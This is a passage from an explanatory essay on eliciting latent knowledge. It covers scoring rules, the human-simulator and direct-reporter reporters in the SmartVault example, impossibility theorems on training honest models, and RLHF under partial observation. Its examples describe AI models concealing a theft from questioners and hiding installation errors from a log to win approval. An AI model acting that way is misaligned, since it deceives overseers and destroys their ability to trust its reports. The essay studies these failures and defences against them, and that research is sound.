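If *c* is the expected value of ℓ(*a*, *y*), her expected penalty is the height at *c* of the tangent to *H* at *r*. Because *H* bends downwards, the tangent lies above it everywhere except at *r*, so she does best to report *r* = *c*, which reduces the penalty to *H*(*c*). Because *H* is increasing, she also does best to give the answer *a* that minimizes *c*. For variance, choosing *H* = log gives the penalty log *r* + (*y* − *a*)²/*r* − 1. Apart from constants, this is the logarithmic score for a normal distribution with mean *a* and variance *r*. It elicits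 the mean and variance of the forecaster's distribution even if that distribution isn't normal, provided that the variance is positive and finite.

### How many numbers does it take?

Lambert and his co-authors introduced a measure of how hard a property is to elicit, which Frongillo and Kash generalised. A property's *elicitation complexity* is the fewest elicitable numbers needed to calculate it. For variance it is 2. A property can fail the convexity test and still have a complexity of 1. For example, the square of the mean is 1 for an outcome certain to be −1 and for one certain to be +1, but 0 for a fair coin toss between them, so no loss elicits it. Its complexity is still 1 because it can be calculated from the mean, which is elicitable.

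Without a restriction, the definition would give every property a complexity of 1, because someone could in principle encode a whole distribution in a single real number and elicit that. Frongillo and Kash therefore allow only *identifiable* properties, which have a test quantity whose expected value is zero exactly when the report is correct. For the mean, this quantity is the outcome minus the report.

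With this restriction, eliciting three different quantiles requires three numbers if the class of distributions is varied enough. If the outcome has *n* possible values, eliciting any property requires at most *n* − 1 numbers, because *n* − 1 probabilities determine the whole distribution. Shannon entropy, which measures how uncertain the outcome is, requires all *n* − 1.

### The most probable answer

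Language models usually answer in words without giving a probability. An honest answer in Friedl and colleagues' sense is then the value to which the model assigns the highest probability, called the mode.

With a finite list of possible answers, the mode, or most probable answer, is easy to elicit. Suppose a forecaster gives sun a probability of 0.5, rain 0.3 and fog 0.2, and earns 1 point for naming the weather that occurs. The forecaster earns 0.5 points on average by naming sun, and less by naming rain or fog. If two answers tie for most probable, either one earns the highest average score. Frongillo and Kash use the same rule, written as a loss of 1 for a wrong answer.

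The rule fails for a continuous quantity, such as temperature measured with unlimited precision, because each exact value has probability zero and so every answer has an expected reward of zero. Rewarding any answer within half a degree of the outcome does give an incentive, but the best answer is then the midpoint of the most probable one-degree interval, which can differ from the mode.

Heinrich proved in 2014 that no other loss elicits the mode either, if the forecaster's distribution can have any probability density. His proof relied on densities with a tall, narrow peak that holds almost none of the probability, so a sample of any size may contain no outcome near the peak. In *Is the mode elicitable relative to unimodal distributions?*, Heinrich-Mertsching and Fissler (2021) proved that the mode is not elicitable even for continuous densities with a single peak. They had doubted that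 the 2014 result mattered much in practice, where densities are usually continuous or have one peak.

Heinrich-Mertsching and Fissler consider densities that are nearly flat across an interval, some with a slight peak at *x*₁ and others with one at *x*₂. A loss that elicits the mode must be lower on average for the report *x*₁ under the first group, and for the report *x*₂ under the second. But as the peaks shrink, both groups approach the same uniform distribution, so in the limit the two reports must have the same average loss over the interval. Applying this to many intervals shows that the two reports must have the same loss for almost every outcome, so the loss can't favour either.

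The mode passes the convexity test, because two densities that both peak at 20 degrees still peak there when mixed. So convex level sets are necessary for elicitability but don't guarantee it. Heinrich-Mertsching and Fissler cite a result by Steinwart and others that they are sufficient under certain regularity conditions. One condition is that the property changes continuously with the distribution, but the mode can jump when the density changes only slightly. Asking for extra numbers made variance elicitable, but it doesn't work for the mode. Dearborn and Frongillo (2018) show in *On the Indirect Elicitability of the Mode and Modal Interval* that no finite set of identifiable properties is enough to calculate the mode.

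A reward of 1 for the right answer elicits the mode of a discrete variable. In an appendix, Friedl and colleagues cite Heinrich for the claim that no scoring rule exists for the mode, and hence none for what they call an honest answer. This is too strong for their setting, because their formal definitions use discrete variables. Elsewhere in the appendix, they also argue that rewarding true answers makes the most probable answer optimal. One of their examples has normally distributed temperatures, but a model that answers to the nearest degree is still choosing among discrete values. Their impossibility theorems do not depend on the claim about the mode. For a question about a hidden fact, the obstacle is that nobody can tell which answer to reward.

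### Why hidden facts are different

Variance, expected shortfall and even the mode of a continuous density are properties of the outcome's distribution. If asking for one number fails, the owner can ask for more or, as a last resort, elicit the entire distribution with a strictly proper scoring rule and calculate the property from it.

The probability of a hidden fact is not, in general, a property of the observed distribution. A property assigns one value to each distribution, but the two SmartVault forecasters disagreed about the diamond even though they predicted the same distribution of footage.

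Even a report of a thousand numbers doesn't help, because those two forecasters still have the same best reports under any score based on the footage. The same holds for a loss that compares two independent runs of the vault, although two draws were enough to extract the variance.

A scoring rule can elicit the probability of a hidden fact if the possible beliefs are suitably restricted, just as it can elicit variance if the mean is fixed. If everyone agrees on the error rates of an informative sensor, applying the Rogan–Gladen formula to each reading gives a number whose expected value is the probability that the diamond is there. Scoring a report by its squared error against that number elicits this probability.

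If the forecaster may have her own view of the error rates, asking her for those too does not let the owner elicit her probability of the diamond. Asking for the mean helps to elicit the variance because a reported mean can be scored against the outcomes themselves. The footage, however, can only be used to score the overall chance that the sensor shows a diamond. Many combinations of error rates and the probability of the diamond give the same overall chance, and no score based on the footage can make a forecaster prefer the combination she believes over the others that give the same chance.

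## What are the human simulator and the direct reporter?

Scoring the predictor on footage doesn't train it to report where the diamond is, so Christiano and colleagues consider training it on questions and answers as well. They picture the predictor working in two stages. The first infers what is happening in the vault, and the second turns that result into predicted footage. A reporter is a second output attached to the first stage. It takes that stage's result and a question, such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?", and produces an answer in words.

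People can't reliably label the training answers for hard cases, so the baseline strategy trains the reporter only on easy ones. In these cases, a weak AI operates the vault, and people can follow everything it does from the footage and the list of actions. It may sometimes tamper with the camera, but only in ways that anyone watching would notice. The hope is that the reporter will also answer honestly when a stronger AI carries out plans that nobody can follow.

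Christiano and colleagues find this initially plausible because the predictor already has to understand the situation to forecast the footage, and putting that understanding into words may be the most natural way to answer questions. But they also describe a reporter that would score perfectly in this training and still fail to report a theft.

### Two models of the vault

Describing what a reporter computes requires an assumption about how the predictor works inside. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* assumes that the predictor uses a Bayes net, a network of linked variables in which fixing some values determines the probabilities of the rest.

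The people who label the answers also have a Bayes net, but its variables differ from the predictor's. The predictor's net might have a variable for each point in space, recording what is there, while a person's might have a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country". To label a case, the labeler looks at the early footage, the actions and the later footage, works out the probabilities of the other variables in the net, and reads off the variables the question is about.

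Real networks and real people are more complicated than this. Christiano and colleagues expect a real predictor to mix shortcuts, deduction and other kinds of reasoning, some of which nobody has thought of. But they doubt that the added complexity would make an honest reporter easier to train, and they would find it odd if a method worked on real networks but failed on such a simple one.

### How each reporter finds its answer

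The direct reporter, also called the "direct translator", converts the predictor's variables into the person's. To locate the diamond, it searches the points in space and checks whether the diamond's position is inside the vault, in the robber's pack or somewhere else. It fills in her other variables the same way, then answers as she would if she held those beliefs.

The human simulator infers what the person would conclude if she saw the early footage, the actions and the predicted later footage, and gives that as its answer. It uses only these inputs, so it ignores most of what the predictor has computed.

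An earlier post by Christiano, *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches*, writes the two methods as formulas. Let *ω* be the footage and *q* the question. A history of the world is *s*′ in the AI's terms and *s* in the person's terms, with probabilities *P*′ and *P*. The function *c* translates the AI's histories into the person's. The answers are then

direct reporter: Answer(*q*, *c*(*P*′(*s*′ | *ω*)))
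human simulator: Answer(*q*, *P*(*s* | *ω*)).

The human simulator and the direct reporter both use the same function, Answer, to turn beliefs in human terms into words. The direct reporter applies Answer to the AI's beliefs, translated into human terms, while the human simulator applies it to the beliefs the person would form from the footage.

The simulator also translates in a sense, but it uses the footage to do so. It starts with one of the AI's histories, predicts what the camera would show, and then finds the human history that best explains that footage. In the post's example, one history has a cat in the room, and in another someone has hacked the camera to show a cat. The function *c* distinguishes the two, but the simulator translates both as "there is a cat in the room".

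Christiano and colleagues also give a version that is nearly precise enough to run as a program. It uses Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to fixed rules. The predictor reasons about individual cells. People see only the number of live cells in large squares of the grid, and they explain these counts with objects, such as one of size five that moves diagonally. Suppose someone asks for the probability that such an object is at a certain place. The direct reporter adds up the probabilities of all the cell histories that have the matching pattern there. The simulator converts each cell history into counts and works out what probability a person who saw those counts would give to the object being there. It therefore gives the same answer for any two histories with the same counts, even if their individual cells differ.

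### An ordinary theft and a hidden one

The two reporters can agree in one case and disagree in another. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose the labeller gives the diamond a 0.9 chance of being on the pedestal before she sees the later footage. She thinks the camera will show a diamond with probability 0.999 if the diamond is there and 0.02 if it is gone.

In the easy case, a thief walks in, takes the diamond and leaves. The predictor gives a probability of 0.99 that the diamond ends up in his bag, and it forecasts footage of an empty pedestal. The direct reporter finds a probability of only 0.01 that the diamond is still on the pedestal, so it answers "no". The simulator applies the labeller's beliefs to the empty pedestal and gets

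0.9 × 0.001 / (0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.98) = 0.009,

so it answers "no" as well. The labeller agrees with both.

In the hard case, the thief exploits a flaw in the camera that no human knows about. The predictor gives a probability of 0.98 that the diamond is in his bag, but it forecasts footage of a diamond on the pedestal. The direct reporter finds a probability of 0.02 that the diamond is still there and answers "no". The simulator applies the labeller's beliefs to the footage of a diamond and gets

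0.9 × 0.999 / (0.9 × 0.999 + 0.1 × 0.02) = 0.998,

so it answers "yes". As a forecast of what the labeller would say, this is excellent.

Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* makes the same comparison using two worlds with identical predicted footage, one where the diamond is safe and one where it is gone. The simulator answers "yes" in both, but the direct reporter's answers differ. The table adds the kinds of cases the baseline strategy would use for training.

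| Case | Footage | Human label | Direct reporter | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond safe | Diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ordinary theft | Empty pedestal | No | No | No |
| Theft with a crooked photo over the lens | Obviously faked diamond | No | No | No |
| Theft with undetectable tampering | Diamond | Yes, if anyone labelled it | No | Yes |

If the owner used the simulator's answers to choose plans, undetectable tampering would get a good rating, as it did when people judged the footage themselves.

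### Why training doesn't separate them

Undetectable tampering is not among the training cases, because nobody could label it correctly. In all the other cases in the table, both reporters match the label. They therefore have the same training loss, so nothing in the data makes gradient descent, which adjusts a network's parameters to reduce the loss, more likely to produce one than the other.

The two reporters tie only if the scoring is fairly lenient and the labels are correct. In the ordinary theft, the reporters' probabilities were 0.01 and 0.009, and a score that compared them with the labeller's probability would slightly favour the simulator. People can also phrase a correct answer in many ways, and a simulator could learn to copy their phrasing. Christiano and colleagues suggest penalising an answer only if a person judges it unambiguously worse than some alternative, which would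 remove most of these small advantages.

Wrong labels break the tie in the simulator's favour if it can predict them. Suppose that good fakes fool the labellers in 100 out of 100,000 training cases. The simulator matches all 100 wrong labels and the direct reporter matches none of them. If each reporter gives its chosen answer a probability of 0.99, the direct reporter's total logarithmic loss is higher by

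100 × (4.605 − 0.010) ≈ 460.

At the same error rate, doubling the data would double the gap. So even if training had a built-in preference for the direct reporter, enough data with predictable mistakes would outweigh it.

Christiano and colleagues nevertheless mostly set labelling errors aside. They see several promising ways to make such errors rare, including training another AI to point out how a label might be wrong. The two reporters would score equally well even with perfect labels, and the researchers think this is more likely to be a fundamental obstacle.

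Because the human simulator and the direct reporter have the same training loss, the result depends on which one training finds more easily. Many absurd rules also fit the training data, such as answering correctly unless the year is 2022 and then saying "banana". Christiano and colleagues expect ordinary regularisation, which discourages needlessly complicated solutions, to rule these out. The human simulator is harder to rule out, because predicting what a person would say is a coherent way of answering questions, and the labels came from people's judgements.

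The human simulator might even be simpler than the direct reporter. The direct reporter needs a translation for each human concept it uses, and that translation could be very long if there is an ontology mismatch, meaning that the AI's concepts don't line up with human ones. The simulator needs a model of how people interpret footage, but no such translation. *World model mismatches* presents this as a real worry but calls the argument "kind of shaky", since nobody has measured how complicated either reporter would be.

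### What counts as a clear failure

An honest answer can still be false, so Christiano and colleagues count a case as a counterexample only if the model understands the question, gives an unambiguously wrong answer, and knows the answer is wrong.

A model understands the question if, for example, it can predict how people would answer almost any hypothetical question about what its words mean. A model that can do this for "diamond" and "still in the room" can't plausibly have misunderstood the owner's question.

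For the answer to be unambiguously wrong, the question should be about something concrete, and the case should not be borderline. Quickly swapping the diamond for a fake and running off with it is plainly a robbery, while replacing its carbon atoms one at a time over many years is less clearly one. Some questions about odd cases still have clear answers. If someone replaces a chair piece by piece within a minute, people can argue about whether it is the same chair, but it would be plainly wrong to say that it looks the same because nothing has happened to it.

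The best evidence that the model knows its answer is wrong is that it correctly predicts an event's consequences while denying the event. In the hidden theft, the predictor forecasts a diamond on the screen because it predicts that the thief will exploit the camera, but the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe. This example meets all three conditions.

These conditions restrict the problem to what Christiano and colleagues call its "narrow" version, in which the model does not have to explain events for which people have no concepts. For example, if tiny machines in someone's brain made him say "7" when asked for a random number, Christiano and colleagues would accept "chance" as the model's explanation. They think honest answers to plain questions may be enough for people to use powerful AI safely, because they could then keep themselves safe and take their time over the harder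 questions.

### Earlier versions of the argument

*Inaccessible Information* (Christiano, 2020) describes a model that predicts what Alice will say next. People can check these predictions and use them to train the model. The model might also have a detailed representation of Alice's thoughts, but nobody can check claims about them, and the model might have no direct way to answer questions about them. Christiano called such information "inaccessible" and thought that AI systems might well acquire important knowledge of this kind.

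Christiano's *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* describes an AI that makes money for its owner and also answers questions. If the AI buys a stock because it expects a merger announcement, the owner wants it to say so. The post proposes the obvious strategy of training the AI on questions that people can answer reliably, which is the later report's baseline strategy. It calls answering honestly the "intended policy" and gaming the loss function the "instrumental policy", a term from Christiano's earlier *Inaccessible Information*.

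The human simulator is one kind of instrumental policy. Evaluators could replace "predict what people would say" with some other loss, and a model could then learn to give whatever answer scores best under that loss. Such a reporter is an evaluation simulator, and the human simulator is the case where the evaluation is a person's judgement of the footage.

At that stage, Christiano worried partly that an AI might already have a model of people because its task required one. It could then reuse that model to answer questions, whereas answering honestly might require new machinery. *World model mismatches* added that simulating people could be easier even if the AI didn't otherwise need to predict them. Christiano also proposed a training method to avoid the first of these problems. *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, whose author had worked on the proposal with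 him, identified many problems with it and ways to patch some of them.

Christiano and colleagues give considerable credit to earlier work by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute on translating goals stated in human terms into an AI's own model of the world. They also say that Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger* discusses essentially the same counterexample. Yudkowsky focused more on errors in the labels, which a sufficiently good learner would attribute to the person pressing the button that supplies the labels.

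### Reasoning from the worst case

Christiano and colleagues describe their method as a game. A "builder" proposes a training strategy, and a "breaker" describes a possible world in which it might fail. The builder says what a good reporter would do in that world, and the breaker describes a bad reporter that the strategy might produce instead. The builder can object that the scenario is inconsistent or that training would find the good reporter. If the objection fails, the builder must propose another strategy. The human simulator is the bad reporter that the breaker describes in response to the baseline strategy.

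The breaker's world only has to be possible, not likely. Christiano and colleagues accept such strict rules because they fear that a method that works for AI of roughly human ability could fail soon afterwards, perhaps with little warning and too little time to invent another. They also think working on paper is faster, since they can reject many strategies in the time it would take to build and test one. If a strategy survives every counterexample, people could use it without first knowing how a future AI will reason.

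A counterexample shows only that a strategy can fail, not how often it would. Because the human simulator and the direct reporter have the same training loss, the loss doesn't indicate which one training is more likely to produce. Astral Codex Ten says that many of the report's objections to proposed solutions will seem "speculative or nitpicky or bizarre", and that its authors admit this. Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* also concedes that such failures "may or may not come up in practice".

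The objection is right that the example of the two reporters refutes only the claim that good performance on easy questions guarantees honesty on hard ones. How likely dishonesty is depends on which kind of reporter training tends to produce, and a hypothetical Bayes net can't settle that. The report's one headline probability is Christiano's estimate of perhaps 50% that a solution to the worst case exists, which doesn't measure how likely dishonesty is.

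*A naive alignment strategy* reports, from seven years of conversations with machine-learning researchers, that a large fraction of those who were optimistic about alignment expected to find some way of getting sufficiently capable models to generalise honestly. Christiano and colleagues describe a second group of optimists, who think that the problem will eventually arise for superintelligent AI, but that weaker systems, whose work people can still check, could help solve it first. Many alignment researchers, however, were very sceptical that the question-answering approach could be made to work at all.

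In *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes*, Christiano asked whether models trained to answer honestly where people can check will also do so where they can't. He thought theory alone shouldn't settle this, and argued that researchers could already learn a lot about it from experiments on existing models.

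## Can the failure be proved?

Christiano and colleagues argued by example, describing a reporter that performs perfectly in training and then conceals a theft. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl and colleagues prove that dishonest answers are the only optimal ones if the evaluator makes predictable mistakes during training, and that the trained model may still be dishonest even if the evaluator makes none. Both results depend on exact definitions of honesty, capability and training, which the paper states using a kind of diagram.

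### The weather reporter as a diagram

A causal influence diagram is a Bayes net with two extra kinds of node. The ordinary nodes stand for facts about the world, and each has a table of probabilities that depend on the nodes with arrows into it. A decision node stands for a choice, and the arrows into it mark what the decision-maker can see. A utility node stands for the score, and the arrows into it mark what the score depends on.

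The diagram for the weather-reporting model has nodes for each measurement (temperature, rainfall and wind speed), sunshine, the question, the model's answer and the score. Sunshine affects the measurements, so an arrow runs from sunshine to each of them. Arrows also run from the measurements and the question to the answer. The score depends on the question, the answer and the measurements. No arrow runs from sunshine to the score, because the developers don't observe sunshine.

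A change of circumstances is a change to one or more of the probability tables. In the paper's example, the temperature table has a mean of 10°C and a standard deviation of 5°C, and moving to a hotter country changes these to 20°C and 4°C. A jammed wind gauge replaces the table for measured wind with one that always gives "no wind".

### Capability, training and honesty

A policy is a rule for choosing answers based on the model's inputs. Friedl and colleagues define an agent as anything that supplies a policy for each set of circumstances, so their results also cover systems that only answer questions. An agent is *robustly capable* if its policy has the highest possible expected score in all of those circumstances. Suppose the wind gauge jams, the model receives this information, and the developers check its answers against another weather station. A robustly capable model stops repeating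 "no wind" and estimates the wind from the temperature and rainfall.

A *training strategy* has three parts: a score that depends only on what the developers observe, a procedure for collecting cases from the circumstances they can arrange, and an algorithm that trains an initial model on those cases.

The paper defines honesty with two diagrams, one of the world as it is and one of the world as the agent believes it to be. An honest answer is the most probable value in the second diagram, given what the agent sees. An agent counts as honest only if it gives only honest answers in every set of circumstances.

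### When honest answers are true

An honest agent can be wrong because it lacks information or because it misunderstands the information it has. The paper's example of misunderstanding is a football referee who believes that someone has bribed his linesmen. Their reports are always correct, so when he discounts one, he makes an honest mistake and disallows a valid goal.

Theorem 4.1 rules out both causes of error. If an agent's observations are good enough to identify the true value of a hidden fact, then above some level of capability its honest answers are the true ones.

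The proof relies on Richens and Everitt's earlier theorem that an agent must have a nearly correct causal model if it does nearly as well as possible across many changes of circumstance. If the agent falls short of the best possible score by at most *δ*, its probabilities are off by at most *Cδ*, for some constant *C*. The observations determine the hidden fact, so the correct model gives its true value a probability of 1. The agent therefore gives the true value at least 1 − *Cδ* and every other value at most *Cδ*. If *Cδ* is below one half, the agent's best guess is right. *C* grows with the number of variables that influence the hidden fact, so a complicated world may require an agent that scores very close to the best possible.

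The condition on information also requires certainty. The paper calls it being "in a position to correctly guess", but an appendix proves that the true value must have probability 1 given what the agent sees. If warm, dry days are sunny 95% of the time, the theorem doesn't apply to sunshine, and an honest reporter will be wrong about one such day in twenty. The theorem takes other conditions from Richens and Everitt. The best policy has to vary with the circumstances, and the agent's answer can't affect anything else that the score depends on.

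### Two goals with the same training score

Rewarding true answers can fail to produce an honest agent, even though Theorem 4.1 seems to support the approach. In the paper's example, a model learns to judge whether code is correct from an engineer's labels. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that the training set has 10,000 pieces of code and the engineer can spot every bug in them, so every label is right. After training, the model is given 1,000 pieces from an adversary, each with a bug that the model can detect and the engineer can't.

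| | Training (10,000 pieces) | Afterwards (1,000 pieces) |
|---|---|---|
| Honest model's answers that are true | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Honest model's answers that match the engineer | 10,000 | 0 |
| Simulator's answers that are true | 10,000 | 0 |
| Simulator's answers that match the engineer | 10,000 | 1,000 |

"Say what is true" and "say what the engineer would say" are different goals, but the same policies are optimal for both throughout training. Friedl and colleagues call such a training environment ambiguous between the two goals.

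Lemma 1 concerns any pair of goals like this and a training strategy that may produce any agent that is optimal in training. If the training environment is ambiguous between the intended goal and another goal that leads to much worse results elsewhere, the strategy may produce an agent that pursues the other goal. The proof is that an agent that pursues the other goal perfectly in all circumstances also behaves optimally for the intended goal in training, so the strategy may produce it. Researchers call this failure *goal misgeneralisation*, because the agent keeps its skill in new circumstances but uses it to pursue the wrong goal.

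### An evaluator who makes predictable mistakes

The theorems about evaluators add a node to the diagram for the evaluator's verdict. The arrows into this node mark what the evaluator can see. The agent scores 1 if its answer matches the verdict and 0 otherwise. The evaluator makes a *learnable mistake* if, given what the agent sees in some training case, the most probable verdict differs from the most probable truth.

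Theorem 5.1 states that if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes in training, every robustly capable agent is dishonest and simulates the evaluator. Suppose the training set also includes 50 pieces of code with subtle bugs that the engineer marks as correct. The honest model then matches 10,000 of the 10,050 labels and the simulator matches all 10,050, so the honest model is no longer optimal.

Random slips, like the evaluator pressing the wrong button 10% of the time, don't change the model's best answer, because the most probable verdict stays the same. But if the engineer missed 60% of the subtle bugs and the model couldn't predict which, its best answer for each would be "correct".

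The theorem also applies only to agents that achieve the best possible score. The honest model in this example still matches 99.5% of the labels, so a model that falls half a percentage point short of the optimum could be honest. Only experiments can show how closely real training approaches the optimum on rare cases.

### An evaluator who makes none

Theorem 5.2, the impossibility result of the title, assumes that the evaluator makes no mistakes in the training circumstances but makes some in others, and that the training strategy is *indifferent* between agents that are robustly capable in training. Under these assumptions, the strategy may produce the evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent. This follows from Lemma 1, because faultless verdicts make training ambiguous between telling the truth and matching the evaluator, and the two goals require different answers where the evaluator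 errs. The proof also covers evaluators that make occasional random mistakes in training, since it requires only that the most probable verdict is always the most probable truth.

The theorem establishes only that the bad outcome may occur, not how likely it is. It is consistent with nearly every training run producing honest results.

The argument depends heavily on indifference, the assumption that training may produce any agent that is optimal in training. Under that assumption, training may produce the simulator if the simulator is optimal. The theorem's main contribution is to show that the simulator stays optimal however good the training labels are. In the abstract, Friedl and colleagues claim that no strategy based only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent. That claim is broader than what they prove because it omits the indifference assumption, which they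 include in their conclusion.

The paper calls a strategy indifferent between two agents if, "for all the developers know", it may produce either. A defender of ordinary training would object that gradient descent is unlikely to be literally indifferent, because it starts from a particular network and reaches some solutions much more easily than others. But under the paper's definition, the theorem still applies if nobody has established that training favours the honest agent. The theorem is best read as requiring developers to have good grounds for thinking that it does.

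*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) can be read as an attempt to supply such a preference. The method trains a model with evaluators of varying quality, conditions it on that quality, and then asks for answers suited to an ideal evaluator. This gives the model a pattern to extend. But training never includes an ideal evaluator, so a model that treats "ideal" as "the best evaluator so far" would fit the training cases equally well.

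Other assumptions make the problem easier. The agent and the developers share the same variables, which rules out ontology mismatch, and every question clearly refers to one of those variables. The evaluator's model of the world is correct, so its mistakes come only from seeing too little. An impossibility result is stronger if it holds under such favourable conditions, although the paper's definition of honesty would no longer apply without shared variables. The theorems also cover only questions about the value of a variable, not questions about causes. The paper dates from June 2026 and seems to have no published reply yet.

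### Is this a different problem from proper scoring?

Friedl and colleagues distinguish their problem from proper scoring and from mechanism design, the branch of economics that designs rules under which people do best by revealing what they privately know. Their example is the Vickrey auction, in which bidders submit sealed bids and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Bidders do best by bidding what the object is worth to them. This works because the auctioneer hands over the object. The people who use a trained model want it to answer questions honestly without being rewarded each time, so training has to produce honesty that lasts when answers aren't scored.

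That distinction is sound, and it separates the paper's two main theorems. Theorem 5.1 is about incentives. The score depends on the verdict, so the best answer is a forecast of the verdict. Theorem 5.2 is about how a model behaves where nobody is scoring it, which the theory of proper scoring does not cover.

The paper also notes that proper scoring rules apply to whole probability distributions, whereas its agents assert a single value such as "The sun is shining". This matters less because a model can state probabilities, and the same argument then applies with small changes. A report is now honest if it gives the agent's own probability, and it is scored against the verdict with the Brier score. If the verdicts are always right in training, reporting the probability that a statement is true and reporting the probability that it will be judged true are the same policy in training but can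 differ elsewhere, so Lemma 1 applies as before.

The counterpart of Theorem 5.1 for probability reports is a stronger negative result. Even random errors that leave the best one-word answer honest, such as occasionally pressing the wrong button, move the best probability report away from what the model believes.

### Feedback from people who see only part of what happened

An earlier set of theorems concerns *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, the usual name for training a system on people's judgements of its behaviour. In the simplest version, a person compares two runs of the system and picks the better one. A standard model of the choice gives each run *s* a total value *G*(*s*), called its return, and assumes that the person prefers *s* to *s*′ with probability

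*P* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*β*(*G*(*s*) − *G*(*s*′)))),

where *β* measures how reliably the person picks the better run. Solving for the difference gives *G*(*s*) − *G*(*s*′) = log(*P*/(1 − *P*))/*β*. With *β* = 1, for example, someone who picks one run 73% of the time values it about 1 unit more. Enough comparisons therefore determine every return up to a constant, which doesn't affect what the best behaviour is.

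This assumes that the person sees everything that happened. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) works out what changes if she sees only part of it, such as a log file. She then forms a belief about what happened and judges each run by the return she expects given the log. Standard training treats her judgement as a judgement of the run itself, so it rewards whatever looks best to her.

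In one of their examples, an assistant has to install CUDA, a software package. It can skip the installation, attempt it normally, or attempt it with a command that hides error messages. A successful installation always shows up in the log. If the log doesn't mention CUDA, the person believes that the assistant hid a failure with probability *p* and didn't try with probability 1 − *p*. Suppose, using returns made up for illustration, that success is worth 6, a visible failure −5, a hidden failure −6 and skipping 0. Suppose also that half of all attempts succeed and that *p* = 0.5. She then values a log that doesn't mention CUDA at 0.5 × (−6) + 0.5 × 0 = −3.

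| Action | True average return | Average return as it looks to the person |
|---|---|---|
| Skip CUDA | 0 | −3 |
| Install, showing errors | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Install, hiding errors | 0 | 1.5 |

Training on her feedback produces an assistant that hides its errors. Showing them would look better to her only if she were much more suspicious, with *p* above 0.83. In Lang and colleagues' experiments with a simulated person, the assistant's switch from hiding errors to showing them happened exactly where the theory predicted.

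Suspicion also has drawbacks. Suppose that only one attempt in ten succeeds and *p* = 0.9. Skipping the installation is still worth 0, but it leaves a silent log that appears to be worth −5.4. A normal attempt is worth −3.9 and appears to be, so the assistant learns to attempt an installation that will probably fail, with the log visible, instead of skipping it.

Lang and colleagues call the first kind of behaviour *deceptive inflation*. The learned policy looks better than the truly best one, and the person overestimates it more. They call the second kind *overjustification*. She underestimates the learned policy less than the truly best one, but it performs worse. They prove that the policy that looks best must show at least one of these faults if it isn't truly best and the truly best policy doesn't look best. For any policy, the average apparent return minus the average true return equals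 the average overestimate minus the average underestimate. The policy that looks best has a higher apparent return and a lower true return than the truly best one, so this difference is larger for it. Its average overestimate must then be larger, or its average underestimate smaller.

Like Theorem 5.1, this result describes what the feedback rewards and needs no assumption about how the model generalises. But it assumes that what happened fully determines what the person sees, and that she doesn't know which policy she is judging. If she knew the policy exactly and reasoned perfectly, she could work out its average return without looking at the log.

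### What the feedback reveals

If developers knew what the person believes on seeing each log, they could infer from her choices the average return she expects for that log, but not always the separate returns behind the average. In the CUDA example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant had turned on error hiding. Suppose she thinks the two cases equally likely and her choices imply an average of 6. She might value both at 6, or she might value success at 106 with error hiding and −94 without it. Her feedback would be the same either way, but a system that inferred the second pair of values would hide errors every time.

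The mathematics resembles the problem of recovering a belief from a sensor's reading. Lang and colleagues collect the person's beliefs in a matrix **B**, which turns returns into the averages she expects. Two sets of returns fit the same feedback if **B** gives the same averages for both, up to a constant. Each return must also be a sum of rewards for the states the system passes through, which sometimes leaves only one set that fits. In that case, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred returns, though the bound on those errors loosens as **B** gets closer to losing information.

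In four test settings, standard training never found the best policy, while training that used the correct beliefs found it in three. The feedback left the returns ambiguous in the fourth setting. It also left them ambiguous in one of the three successful settings, and Lang and colleagues attribute that success to luck.

Here the developers don't know the person's values, whereas Friedl and colleagues study a model's answers about facts. But the two problems are connected. Lang and colleagues suggest that before giving feedback, the person could ask the system what happened, which would bring her closer to seeing everything. That would require a system that reports honestly on things she can't see, and training such a system on her feedback would face the limits established by Theorems 5.1 and 5.2.

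Later work relaxes some of the assumptions. People don't form beliefs about every detail of a run, so Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, describe beliefs about a few features, such as whether a robot hand has grasped a ball. If a person approves of a run because she wrongly thinks the hand has grasped the ball, the developers can attribute her approval to grasping rather than to what the hand did. The ambiguity disappears if her beliefs across all observations are varied enough to span the combinations of features that can occur. Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, study the reverse case, in which the learning system can't see the full state.

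In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) add a monitor that sees everything the agent did and is rewarded for exposing deception. A verifier checks the monitor's accusations, and the agent incurs a penalty for each one the verifier confirms. They prove that the agent does best by avoiding deception if the penalties outweigh the gains from it and the verifier's errors are less than half the reward for a correct accusation. A verifier that can't recognise a subtle bug when the monitor points it out would fail the second condition.

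## Can better data or a preference among reporters fix it?

Friedl and colleagues' impossibility theorem applies when the honest reporter and the simulator score equally well in training and training favours neither. Developers could therefore look for training cases that the simulator gets wrong, or change training to favour the honest reporter. Christiano and colleagues tried both. For each remedy, they looked for a bad reporter that training could still produce, and the ones they found became steadily more capable.

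### Better answers to train on

Extra sensors let people label more kinds of theft correctly. A guard who visits the vault and writes a report also counts as a sensor. But in the worst case that Christiano and colleagues consider, the AI incapacitates the guard and writes the report itself. A human simulator still misses any theft that fools every sensor, as with the scales under the pedestal.

The labels could instead come from someone who knows more than the observers. A trusted person operates the vault by hand, tries to fool the people watching, and then labels the case herself. Suppose a person could think of a hundred software vulnerabilities in the camera, and the operator exploits one of them. An observer who checks three at random will miss it 97% of the time and conclude that nobody has tampered with the camera. A reporter that simulates the observer makes the same mistakes, and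 the operator's labels count them as errors, so the direct reporter now has the lower loss.

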